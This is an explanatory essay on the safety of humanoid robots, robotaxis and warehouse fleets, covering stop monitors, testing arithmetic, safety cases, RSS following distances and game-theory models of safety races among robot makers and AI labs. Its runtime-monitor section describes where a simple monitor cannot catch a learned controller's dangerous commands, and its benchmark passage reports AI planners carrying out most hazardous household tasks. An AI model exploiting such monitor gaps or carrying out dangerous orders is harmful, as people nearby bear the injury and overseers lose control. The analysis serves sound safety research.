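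A more ambitious detector would warn the robot before it gets into a position from which it cannot stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated thousands of emergency stops by a G1, recorded whether the robot fell or hit something, and trained a neural network on the results. When they set the network to catch 99% of the unsafe states in simulation, it correctly classified only 62% of the safe ones, so the robot would often have stopped unnecessarily. On data from five new runs of the real robot, it caught 94% of the unsafe states and correctly classified 70% of the safe ones. In simulation, a floor with extra grip reduced the share of unsafe states it caught from 89% to 75%.

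A detector that catches 99% of unsafe states does not necessarily satisfy SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade roughly equivalent to performance level d, though Sun and colleagues suggest it does. It would stay below the grade's limit of one miss per million hours only if unsafe states arose less than once in 10,000 hours. In the team's simulated runs, about 28% of evenly sampled moments were unsafe. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the detector, wrote five months later that it provides a probability, not a guarantee that could support certification.

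The fourth remedy is to keep people at a distance from the robot. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case response time of 1.1 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres. In the 1.3 seconds that the G1 took in the slowest communication test, the same person would cover 2.1 metres.

A larger robot that might still fall after stopping needs much more room. Suppose a humanoid of Digit's height also takes 1.1 seconds to stop and is walking towards the person at 1 metre per second. It advances about 0.6 metres while stopping, and could then fall forward by its own height, 1.81 metres. The total is 1.76 + 0.6 + 1.81, or about 4.2 metres, and a circle of that radius covers 55 square metres.

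Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that no warehouse can surround each of 150 robots with "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If Diez meant feet, each enclosure would cover 19 square metres, about a third of the circle's area. The enclosure can be smaller because people cannot walk through its walls, but the circle moves with the robot, so people can use the floor again once the robot has passed.

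### What Agility unveiled in September 2026

Agility presented Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without barriers. AI software uses the robot's sensor data to detect people, and the robot steers around them, stops or sits down. A separate safety controller triggers these protective responses. Digit also signals its next movement with visual cues and sounds. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

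Agility calls this "cooperative safety", which is narrower than collaborative safety. In a 2025 talk reported by Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, explained that a cooperative robot shares a space with people but does not handle the same objects, whereas a collaborative robot and a person can touch the same object at once. She said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids at the time.

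Digit's weight makes it hard to permit contact with people. If the robot and a 23 kg load count as a single mass of 152 kg, the formula for a free impact on the chest allows a speed of 0.31 metres per second, about a fifth of walking pace. For someone with their back to a wall, the limit is 0.07 metres per second. Counting the whole robot as one rigid mass is pessimistic, but even with a much lower estimate of the mass, the robot would have to move slowly.

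Most of the evidence in September came from earlier versions of Digit, which had worked behind barriers. Agility also reports that Digit passed a field safety inspection at a customer's site, according to *Meet your robotic coworker*, on the blog of the technology vendor Gend. An inspection of one installation is weak evidence that a new model is safe to work without a fence.

Agility had announced functions and delivery dates for Digit 5. Neither Claims Journal nor 凤凰网 reported a certificate or any results from tests with people, and 凤凰网 noted that the functions still had to be proven in real workplaces. NVIDIA, whose computer Digit uses to detect people, announced that Agility was joining its inspection laboratory. CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system* explains that the laboratory prepares partners for certification by outside firms such as TÜV Rheinland, so joining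 it does not amount to certification.

Agility has also brought in FORT Robotics to supply a stop system that does not depend on Digit's own sensors (Koetsier, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, October 2026). The system includes a handheld pendant that lets a supervisor halt a robot. This extra layer is worthwhile, but the pendant works only if the supervisor notices the danger in time, and the robot still has to stop without falling.

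Before the launch, Agility's chief executive said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that cooperative safety was "a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it." The public evidence does not yet support that claim. More than $300 million of orders depend on Agility meeting its specifications and delivery dates, so the company has good reason both to finish the safety work and to finish it quickly.

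### How a learned controller turns words into movement

A learned controller is software that chooses a robot's actions and was trained on data instead of written rule by rule. Some only keep a robot balanced. Others, known as vision-language-action models, turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements.

The model converts the images and the words into lists of numbers, which a large neural network combines. Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet. They train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often steered by a person, and adjust its internal values until its output resembles the recorded movements. RT-2, a model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, outputs a short string of numbers for how far to move, turn and close the gripper, with 256 possible values for each. Many newer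 models produce a short burst of smooth movement instead. The robot carries out the movement, takes new pictures and repeats the cycle.

An engineer can inspect all of the possibly billions of values in such a network and still not know what the robot will do in a kitchen that isn't in the recordings. Hsu (2026) argues in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing safety frameworks suit deterministic machines in controlled settings.

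Unfamiliar scenes are one source of failure. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit points to homes with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. iMerit has a commercial interest in the need for more data, but the difficulty is real. A robot trained only on opaque cups may reach straight through a clear one and knock it over.

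Ambiguous orders cause a different kind of error. If a table holds dirty plates, a lit candle and somebody's heart tablets, a robot told to "clear the table" has to guess which of them the person wants left alone.

The hardest failures to detect are those in which the robot does exactly what it was told. A robot told to give a child a cup that happens to contain bleach may grasp the cup firmly, carry it without spilling and hand it over gently. Every measurement of speed, force and position would look right, even though the child is in danger.

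### How much testing would be enough

Since engineers cannot check a learned controller rule by rule, a maker might try to establish its safety through testing alone. The 3/*n* rule applied earlier to Digit's record also shows how long the test must be. At a constant rate of *λ* dangerous failures per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*λn*), and setting that chance at 5% gives:

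*n* = ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*

For one failure per million hours, the least demanding rate within performance level d, the test takes about three million hours without a failure, or some 340 years for a single robot running day and night. If the robot fails once, the test takes about 4.7 million hours.

The 65,000 hours of earlier Digits are about 2% of three million. A fleet of 800 robots working sixteen hours a day would reach three million hours in 234 days, but customers would be working beside them the whole time. A maker that relies on this kind of evidence has to put the robots into service before it knows whether they are safe enough.

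Staged tests can shorten the wait. If a robot in normal service meets a person ten times an hour, one failure per million hours is one per ten million encounters, and the maker needs 30 million encounters without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Staging one every ten seconds would take about 83,000 robot-hours, or five weeks for 100 robots running continuously. The calculation assumes that staged encounters are as varied as real ones. If the test staff always walk upright in good light, the tests provide little evidence that the robot is safe around someone crawling under a shelf.

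Software updates create another problem, because retraining can change a learned controller's behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. If a maker updated its 800 robots every month and none of the old evidence carried over, each version would accumulate about 384,000 hours of operation. Even with no failures, the maker could not show a failure rate below about eight per million hours. In practice some evidence will carry over, but the maker has to justify how much. Repeating old tests helps find new faults in the situations they cover, but it can miss faults in situations nobody thought to test.

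### A simple monitor that can overrule the controller

The main engineering answer is a runtime monitor, a much simpler program that can override the learned controller. Agility says its on-board safety controller steps in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. The Italian firm Generative Bionics also combines AI with independent safety controls, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

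The learned controller selects a movement, and the monitor compares it with fixed limits on speed, force, reach and distance from people. The monitor then allows the movement, slows it down or stops the robot. Because the monitor contains only a few rules, engineers can check them all, run them on two channels and calculate a performance level. If an update changes only the learned controller, most of the evidence about the monitor still holds.

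This can greatly reduce the testing needed. If the controller commands something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 1,000, together they fail once in a million hours. A maker could support the controller's figure with about 3,000 failure-free hours and the monitor's with about 3,000 staged dangerous commands.

But the calculation holds only if the monitor can recognise every kind of danger. If 1% of the dangerous commands are of a kind it cannot detect, those commands alone cause a failure every 100,000 hours, which is ten times the target rate. The cup of bleach belongs in this group. A monitor can limit how fast the robot moves the cup and how hard it grips, but it cannot tell bleach from water. The maker could forbid the robot to carry open containers, but that would make it much less useful in a kitchen. The maker could also add a second model to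 identify the contents, but that model would need the same kind of testing as the first.

Humanoids present two further difficulties. First, a rule such as "stop if a person is within four metres" is simple only after the person has been located, and Digit 5 uses AI software to do that. Agility acknowledges that makers need to measure how often such software fails and keep checking it after deployment. Second, the monitor needs a safe action to fall back on. For a walking robot, that action is a balanced stop or a crouch, and Ding and colleagues could not supply its failure rate.

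The monitor also cannot forbid all contact. Wise pointed out that warehouse carts stay safe by avoiding things, whereas a humanoid is useful mainly because it touches them. Its monitor has to allow a firm grip on a plastic bin but prevent the same grip on the hand of someone holding the bin.

### Tests of judgement about everyday danger

Researchers have begun to measure the judgement that a simple monitor lacks. In March 2025 Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the ASIMOV benchmark. They used AI to generate undesirable situations from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes, then compared models' verdicts with human judgements. The highest agreement was 84.3%, from a model given automatically generated written rules.

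SafeAgentBench, which first appeared in December 2024, uses a simulator to test whether AI systems that plan a household robot's actions will refuse dangerous tasks. It has 750 tasks and covers ten types of hazard. In the revised version of the study, the most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions.

Many ordinary jobs are safe if the robot takes precautions, so refusal is not always the right response. IS-Bench, from 2025, contains 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks, and checks whether the robot takes each precaution at the right point in the task. Prompting the models to reason about safety improved their precautions, but often made them less likely to finish the job.

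Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and probably score higher. Even a much better score would be hard to convert into a failure rate per hour, because benchmarks deliberately concentrate dangerous situations that a real robot might meet once a month. A model that recognises bleach in a written description may also fail to detect the bottle beside the cup. To show an error rate below one in 1,000, a model would still have to answer about 3,000 new questions without a mistake.

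### Combining the evidence in a safety case

None of this evidence is sufficient by itself, so makers can combine it in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The maker divides the overall claim into smaller ones and supports each separately. For an unfenced humanoid that carries bins in a warehouse, part of the case might look like this.

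| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects people in time | Staged encounters, records from service | Unusual postures, clothing or lighting |
| It stops without falling | Stops at every stage of a step, with and without a load | Too few trials, different floors |
| A fall would not hit anyone | Measured stopping distances, size of the clear zone | People who walk faster than assumed |
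| It does not carry out harmful orders | Benchmark scores, restrictions on what it may handle | Dangers that the tests left out |

A high score in one row cannot make up for a gap in another, because a robot that detects every person is still unsafe if it falls on one of them. After a software update, the maker can also use the table to trace which claims depend on the changed software and repeat the tests for those claims.

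Developers can often strengthen a safety case most by narrowing the robot's stated use. If a warehouse keeps chemicals out of the robot's aisles, the case no longer depends on whether a model can recognise bleach. A maker of home robots cannot count on chemicals being kept away, so it must rely far more on the robot's judgement, for which the evidence is weakest.

A maker can write a safety case on its own, but then it also chooses the claims, the tests and the acceptable level of risk. It may interpret doubtful results in its own favor, particularly when a delivery date is near. Two makers can also test on different floors and at different walking speeds, and accept different fall rates. While ISO's standard for balancing robots remains a draft, a buyer who reads both safety cases may be unable to tell which robot is safer.

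## Risks that come from other makers' robots and shared parts

Even a good safety case depends on assumptions about machines the maker did not build. A robot shares roads and warehouse aisles with other companies' robots, and it may contain the same chips and software. However much a maker spends on safety, it still has to guess how hard a rival's robot will brake, and its own robots can still contain a supplier's mistakes.

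### How closely one driverless car can follow another

Engineers have expressed this kind of guess as a number for driverless cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. On a busy motorway, for example, a car surrounded by others has nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. The three therefore aimed for a car that never causes an accident.

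The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. RSS assumes a bad case, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes hard while the car behind speeds up until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe gap, in simplified notation, is:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes time *ρ* to respond, accelerates at no more than *a* during that time, and then brakes at no less than *b*. The car ahead brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the car ahead travels while stopping, which leaves more room for the car behind.

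Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car behind responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² at most and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The required gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

Whenever the gap falls to this minimum, the car behind has to respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the gap is long enough again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst case at that moment, so the car stops in time. The same reasoning applies each time the gap gets too short.

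The maker of the car behind can control *ρ*, *a* and *b*, but *B* depends on the car ahead. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the car behind needs a gap of about 45 metres. With a gap of only 40 metres, the car behind could hit the stationary car at 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h), even though its maker had followed its own rule. The other maker may have fitted stronger brakes to protect pedestrians, which would also have made its car more dangerous to follow.

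Better brakes on the car behind shorten the gap, to 22 metres if it can always brake at 6 m/s², but they do not remove the extra 5 metres. A developer can stop relying on the other maker only by assuming that the car ahead could stop instantly, which removes the last term and increases the gap to 65 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane would then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590, and other drivers would probably move into the longer gaps.

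Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set values such as *B*, because each one is an assumption that road users make about one another. They also show that if everyone kept to the assumptions and responded properly, no collisions would occur in the situations the model covers. But their proof covers only driving decisions, and it assumes that the sensors have detected the other car and that the brakes work.

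### Robotaxis that meet head-on

Two cars driving towards each other depend on one another even more. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, explains that they share responsibility for avoiding a collision. At 10 metres per second, with the same response time, acceleration and braking as before, each car needs about 20 metres to stop. If they start 41 metres apart and only one brakes, the other can still hit it, even if it brakes correctly.

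After two cars stop for each other, one of them has to go first. In October 2026, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox blocked each other on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. According to 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly tried to reverse out of the way. Human drivers would have settled this with a wave or a glance, but these cars had no way to negotiate with other makers' cars. RSS includes the rule that right of way is "given, not taken", which prevents collisions but does not determine which car should give way.

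About a week later, also in Austin, a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab. A second Waymo was waiting behind the Cybercab, so it could not get out, although it had apparently done nothing wrong. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) contrasts the incident with Waymo's own figures, which show 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles.

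Those figures make it unlikely that encounters between robots of different brands have injured many people so far, but they are weak evidence about the risk on streets full of competing robotaxis. Tesla opened Cybercab rides in Austin to the public only in September 2026, and its robotaxi fleet in Texas passed 1,000 vehicles in late October. Herger (2026) points out in *First Robotaxi Triell* that developers trained these cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in different ways. A maker's road tests therefore go out of date when a rival launches a new car or updates its software, even if the maker changes nothing.

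Small robots can also endanger much larger vehicles. A delivery robot in Estonia entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus, injuring nine people (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). The company that built the bus could have done little to prevent the collision.

### Several brands in one warehouse

Warehouse robots move slowly, so their makers can assume worse behaviour from other robots without needing much larger gaps. Suppose two carts are moving at 2 metres per second, and the one behind responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 1 m/s² and brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more. If the cart ahead brakes at no more than 3 m/s², the RSS formula gives a gap of 2.5 metres. Assuming that the cart ahead could stop instantly raises this to only 3.2 metres.

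A warehouse, unlike a public street, can also have a central computer that directs all the robots. If the robots come from different makers, this fleet controller needs a common language to communicate with them. VDA 5050, an interface developed by the German carmakers' and machinery makers' associations, provides one. Version 3.0, which VDA (2026) announced in April, added rules for robots that plan their own routes.

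VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) lets a fleet controller manage right of way. The controller can close a crossing, for instance, until it gives a robot permission to enter. If no answer arrives in time, the robot has to stay out. If the controller withdraws permission while the robot is inside, the controller must treat the crossing as occupied until the robot confirms the change. These precautions are sensible, but the interface has no rules for deciding which robot goes first or how to clear a deadlock, so each supplier of fleet controllers writes its own.

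Robots also report some safety information. A robot tells the controller whether its emergency stop is active and whether something has entered its protective field, the area that its scanner or bumper guards. It also supplies its maximum deceleration with a full load, which is close to the *B* in the RSS formula. Another maker's robot could not safely rely on any of this, for several reasons:

- The information goes to the controller, which may or may not pass it on to other robots.
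- The robot sends its status by wireless without checking that the message arrived.
- An empty robot may brake harder than a fully loaded one.
- A robot that loses its connection carries on to the end of the route the controller has already released, so the controller cannot count on stopping it remotely.

VDA says that nobody should treat the document as a safety standard. KIT, the German university that leads the technical work, says that the vehicles themselves must comply with local safety standards.

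Other schemes also separate communication from safety. ISO (2026) published ISO 21423, a standard on communication between industrial mobile robots, on 14 October, and its scope states that "there are no safety requirements". An American scheme from the industry group MassRobotics shares each robot's position, speed and direction, but Choi, of the navigation company BlueBotics, notes that vehicles using it still need a separate safety system. The OPC Foundation's data format for industrial equipment includes a robot's safety state for information only. Singapore Standards' *TR 130:2025* (2025) covers buildings with several fleets but does not specify how to resolve traffic conflicts between them.

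Leaving safety out makes sense because wireless messages get lost, and a robot has to protect the people around it even when the network is down. If one maker's cart relied on another maker's message to avoid a worker, neither company alone could calculate the performance level of the whole chain. It is simpler for each robot to treat the others as obstacles and use its own sensors to stop for them.

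That works well for carts that can stop anywhere, but less well for walking robots. If a cart cuts in front of a humanoid, the humanoid may have to stop in the middle of a step, when it is most likely to fall. The cart has no data indicating that it should leave more room. VDA 5050's list of drive types includes several kinds of wheeled robot but no legged ones, although makers can add their own entries. For now, the warehouse operator can keep the two apart with closed zones if it knows about the problem. ISO also handles interoperability and safety separately, with one working group for communication between industrial mobile robots and another for their safety.

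### One fault in many robots

Robots that never operate near each other can still fail for the same reason, because competing makers may buy the same scanner, build on the same AI model or use the same software library to detect people. Agility, for example, uses Nvidia's Halos toolkit, a safety component that its rivals can also adopt.

Tesla designs its own driving computers but still depends on other companies' designs. Elon Musk told shareholders that a hardware bug in an older Tesla chip leaves it with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth instead of the third or so that Tesla intended. He blamed another company's design inside the chip, which is in roughly 4 million cars, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, though he had an interest in blaming a supplier. The bug limits performance and is not in itself a safety failure, but a flaw in a braking or detection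 component could spread just as widely.

Sharing a component can make every brand faulty at once, even if it does not increase the average number of faults. Suppose ten makers each write their own detection software, and each has a 2% chance of leaving a serious flaw in it. A customer whose robots are faulty can almost certainly switch to another brand. If all ten instead use one library with the same 2% chance of a flaw, the expected number of faulty brands is unchanged, but any flaw affects all ten, so the customer has no sound brand to switch to.

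Shared components can also undermine a single robot's backups. For example, a robot might have two detection systems from different suppliers, each of which misses one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person about once in a million encounters. But if 5% of each system's misses come from a library that both suppliers use, both miss the same person about once in 20,000 encounters. The maker may not know about the library, because suppliers don't always disclose what their products contain.

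Makers that share a component can gather evidence of its safety much faster than each could alone. If each of ten makers has run the same version of a library for 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, each alone can claim a rate no higher than one per 100,000 hours. Together they have three million hours, enough to claim a rate no higher than one per million. This only works if the makers use the library in similar ways and report failures to one another or to the supplier, because a failure that one company hides makes every maker's claim wrong.

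Robots that run identical software also make identical decisions. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco, apparently because none would cross a double solid line to pass it. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in the same city over the Fourth of July weekend. Both incidents involved one company's fleet, but if several companies licensed the same driving model, cars of different brands could get stuck in the same way at the same time.

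### When somebody attacks a fleet

Random faults in a fleet of a thousand robot arms would usually occur one at a time, on different days and in different factories. An attacker who finds a security flaw in the arms' shared software could affect all thousand at once, at a time of their choosing. Performance levels do not account for this, because they assume that nobody causes failures on purpose.

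A maker can do a lot to protect its own robots. It can make them reject any software update it has not digitally signed and keep the safety controller separate from the network so that an intruder cannot disable the safety stop. But the maker cannot secure the customer's network or other brands' robots connected to it. An intruder who takes over one maker's robot might use it to send false information to the fleet controller, which directs every other robot on the site.

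VDA 5050 leaves cybersecurity to whoever sets up the system, and standards for securing mixed fleets are still incomplete. Most of the humanoid safety studies that Sárosi reviewed concentrated on physical safety, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity.

### Why a careless neighbour can make caution less worthwhile

Careless firms add to other firms' risk and can also reduce what those firms gain from protecting themselves. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) worked this out for airlines in *Interdependent Security*. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bomb was in a bag that had started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt or London. An airline that screened only its own passengers' bags would still have been exposed to unscreened bags from other airlines.

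The same reasoning applies to two robot makers, A and B, whose fleets share a warehouse network. If an intruder causes a serious accident, the customer cancels both contracts, and each maker loses *L* = 100. An unprotected maker has a chance *p* = 0.1 of losing its contract through a flaw in its own robots. It also has a chance *q* = 0.3 of losing it through the other maker's robots if those are unprotected. Each maker can spend *c* = 8 to secure its own robots completely, but this doesn't stop intruders who come through the other maker's robots.

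If B protects its robots, A faces only the risk from its own robots. Protection saves A an expected *pL* = 10 and costs 8, so it is worth buying. If B does not protect its robots, A has a 30% chance of losing the contract anyway, which would waste its spending on protection. Protection then saves A an expected *p*(1 − *q*)*L* = 7, which is less than it costs. The table shows each maker's expected cost.

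| | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 38, B: 10 |
| **A does not protect** | A: 10, B: 38 | A: 37, B: 37 |

The outcome is stable if both makers protect or if neither does, because a maker that switched alone would pay more. Stopping would raise its cost from 8 to 10 in the first case, and starting would raise it from 37 to 38 in the second. The makers can therefore get stuck paying 37 each when they could each pay 8, even though each is acting sensibly given what the other does.

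With more firms, persuading a few to protect their robots may be enough to make the rest follow. Suppose five makers share the warehouse, and each unprotected one spreads its 0.3 evenly over the other four, so each faces a chance of 0.075 from it. Protection then saves a maker 10 × 0.925ᵐ, where *m* is the number of other makers that are unprotected. It saves 7.3 with four unprotected neighbours, 7.9 with three, and 8.6 with two. Since protection costs 8, no maker gains by going first. But once two makers have protected their robots, each of the other three has only two unprotected neighbours, so protection saves it more than it costs.

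A small subsidy, about 0.7 to the first maker and 0.1 to the second, would be enough to start the process, and the expected cost to all five would fall from about 171 to 40. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, show that the smallest group that can tip the rest is also the cheapest to move. The process could also start without a subsidy. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require members to screen bags, and that members could refuse transfers from airlines that did not. Similarly, a warehouse operator could refuse to connect unsecured robots to its network.

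### Where the model fits robots

The model fits best when a single event could end a business or a contract, and when harm can spread from one company's robots to another's. Security flaws on shared networks meet both conditions, but more makers may need to protect themselves before the rest find it worthwhile than in the warehouse example. There, harm from one maker reaches only one other, as a bomb in a bag destroys only one plane, whereas a computer virus can reach every maker. If 21 makers share a network, and each unprotected one has a 10% chance of passing a virus to any given other maker, protection costing 8 is worthwhile only after 18 makers already have it.

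The model fits ordinary collisions much less well, because it assumes that a firm can suffer the loss only once. Heal and Kunreuther (2003) named a later paper, *You Only Die Once*, after this assumption, and an appendix published by the National Academies lists it among the conditions that lead firms to invest too little. A maker whose robots have two accidents usually pays for both. If losses add up this way, protecting its own robots saves the maker 10 whatever other makers do, so spending 8 is always worthwhile.

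It also assumes that a firm's protection is useless against harm from others. That is roughly true when an intruder comes in through a trusted partner's robots, but a car can protect itself by leaving a longer gap behind vehicles that might brake hard. For this kind of protection the incentive can reverse, as it does with vaccination. A firm gains more from caution when its neighbours are dangerous, and is tempted to save money by relying on them when they are careful. For instance, a robotaxi that keeps edging forward gets through more quickly if the others always reverse.

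Finally, the calculation counts only the maker's own losses. If injured workers or passers-by bear 40 of the 100, protection saves the maker at most 6 and costs 8. Neither maker then protects its robots, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both did. Getting a few firms to protect their robots no longer leads the rest to follow, because the makers are now in a prisoner's dilemma.

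## Why competition can lower safety

Two makers that compete for the same customers can make each other's robots less safe, even if their robots never meet and share no parts or networks. Whether a maker spends another year on testing depends on how much it gains by releasing its robot early and how much it loses if something goes wrong.

### Two makers and one decision

Suppose two companies are developing similar humanoid warehouse robots. Each has to decide whether to test its robot fully or launch it early, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows each company's profit in millions of dollars, after subtracting testing costs and its own share of accident costs.

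| | B tests fully | B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: 6, B: 6 | A: 1, B: 8 |
| **A launches early** | A: 8, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 3 |

If B tests, A earns 8 by launching early and 6 by testing. If B launches early, A earns 3 by doing the same and 1 by testing. Launching early therefore earns A 2 more whatever B does, and B is in the same position. In this prisoner's dilemma, both launch early and earn 3 each, although they could have earned 6 each by testing.

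A promise from B would not help, because A would still gain 2 by launching early even if it were certain that B would keep its word. Any expected cost above 2 for launching early would make testing the better choice. For example, a fine of 25 with a one-in-ten chance of having to pay it has an expected cost of 2.5. A would then earn 5.5 by launching early against a careful rival and 0.5 against a hasty one, less than it would earn by testing in either case. If both companies respond by testing, neither pays the fine and both earn 6.

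The cost has to apply to both companies. If only A faced it, A would test, B would launch early, and A would earn 1 while B earned 8. A country that regulates only its own makers could put them in A's position.

Companies usually launch more than one robot, which gives them another reason to be careful. Suppose two makers both test their robots before launch, but if one launches early, the other launches early from then on. Launching early raises a maker's payoff by 2 once, then lowers it by 3 on every later launch. If each launch has at least a 40% chance of being followed by another, a maker does at least as well by testing. A start-up that may run out of money before its next model has less to lose from retaliation, so it may launch early even when an established firm would not.

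### When each maker would wait if the other did

Now suppose that launching early against a careful rival yields a payoff of 5 instead of 8, perhaps because customers distrust a hastily tested robot when a better-tested one is on sale. The other payoffs stay the same. If B tests, A now does better by testing too (6 instead of 5). If B launches early, A still does better by launching early (3 instead of 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

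What A should do depends on how far it trusts B. If *p* is the chance that B will test, A should test when:

6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*)

This holds when *p* is above two-thirds. If each maker had reliable evidence that the other was testing, such as an inspector's report, neither would want to break the agreement, so they may not need a fine. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a 2021 review by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, similarly states that collective action is generally easier when individual and collective interests converge than when they diverge.

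Some AI executives have described their position in much this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also preferred that outcome but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

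If both firms are rational, know this about each other and can see at once when the other stops, they stop by a predictable point. A firm that stops at that point can count on its rival to follow. But in a version of the model where a firm suspects that its rival might never stop, low trust always leads to a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster.

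Better monitoring can at first make firms less likely to stop early. If a firm will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to keep going until it has confirmation. If both firms wait, neither stops early. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

### What normally makes companies careful

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, ask why AI companies might fall into such a race when many other industries do not. They name three things that give companies an incentive to make safe products: the market, liability law and regulation. Customers pay less for a product they believe is dangerous, courts can make the company pay for injuries, and regulators can fine it or require it to invest in safety.

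Pharmaceutical companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they do not usually compete by skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that existing incentives, together with self-regulation, make drug companies bear much of the cost of unsafe products. Even when competition pushes safety down, these incentives raise the lowest level it can reach.

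They expected the same incentives to be weaker for AI for several reasons. Buyers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, and the developer itself may misjudge it. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and companies can move to countries with looser ones. If progress came in sudden leaps, a company might gain a huge lead before customers or courts could react.

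To examine a bad case, Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they recognize that staff and managers often care about the people their products affect. They also assume that the first company to market gains at least a moderate advantage.

They then identify five factors that help rivals cooperate on safety. The stag hunt above shows how each one works. The robot examples are illustrations.

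| Factor | Change in the game | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each maker thinks it likelier that the other will test | An inspector confirms both makers' test plans |
| Shared upside | Both test: 6 rises to 7 | Customers let well-tested robots work outside fences |
| Low exposure | Testing alone: 1 rises to 2 | Customers reserve orders for a robot still in testing |
| Low advantage | Launching early alone: 5 falls to 4 | Large buyers refuse robots without test results |
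| Shared downside | Both launch early: 3 falls to 2 | Accidents put buyers off humanoids in general |

Changing any one of the four payoffs by 1 lowers the trust that A needs from two-thirds to one-half. In the original prisoner's dilemma, more trust does not help. Changing a single payoff by 1 does not help either, because launching early would still have the higher payoff in at least one situation. A meeting at which makers exchange assurances could therefore solve the stag hunt but fail completely in the prisoner's dilemma, while a large enough penalty would work in both.

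### Knowing how strong the rivals are

In both games, each maker either tests or does not. Real companies can cut safety a little at a time, and how much they cut may depend on how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams racing to build a very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e*, the "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

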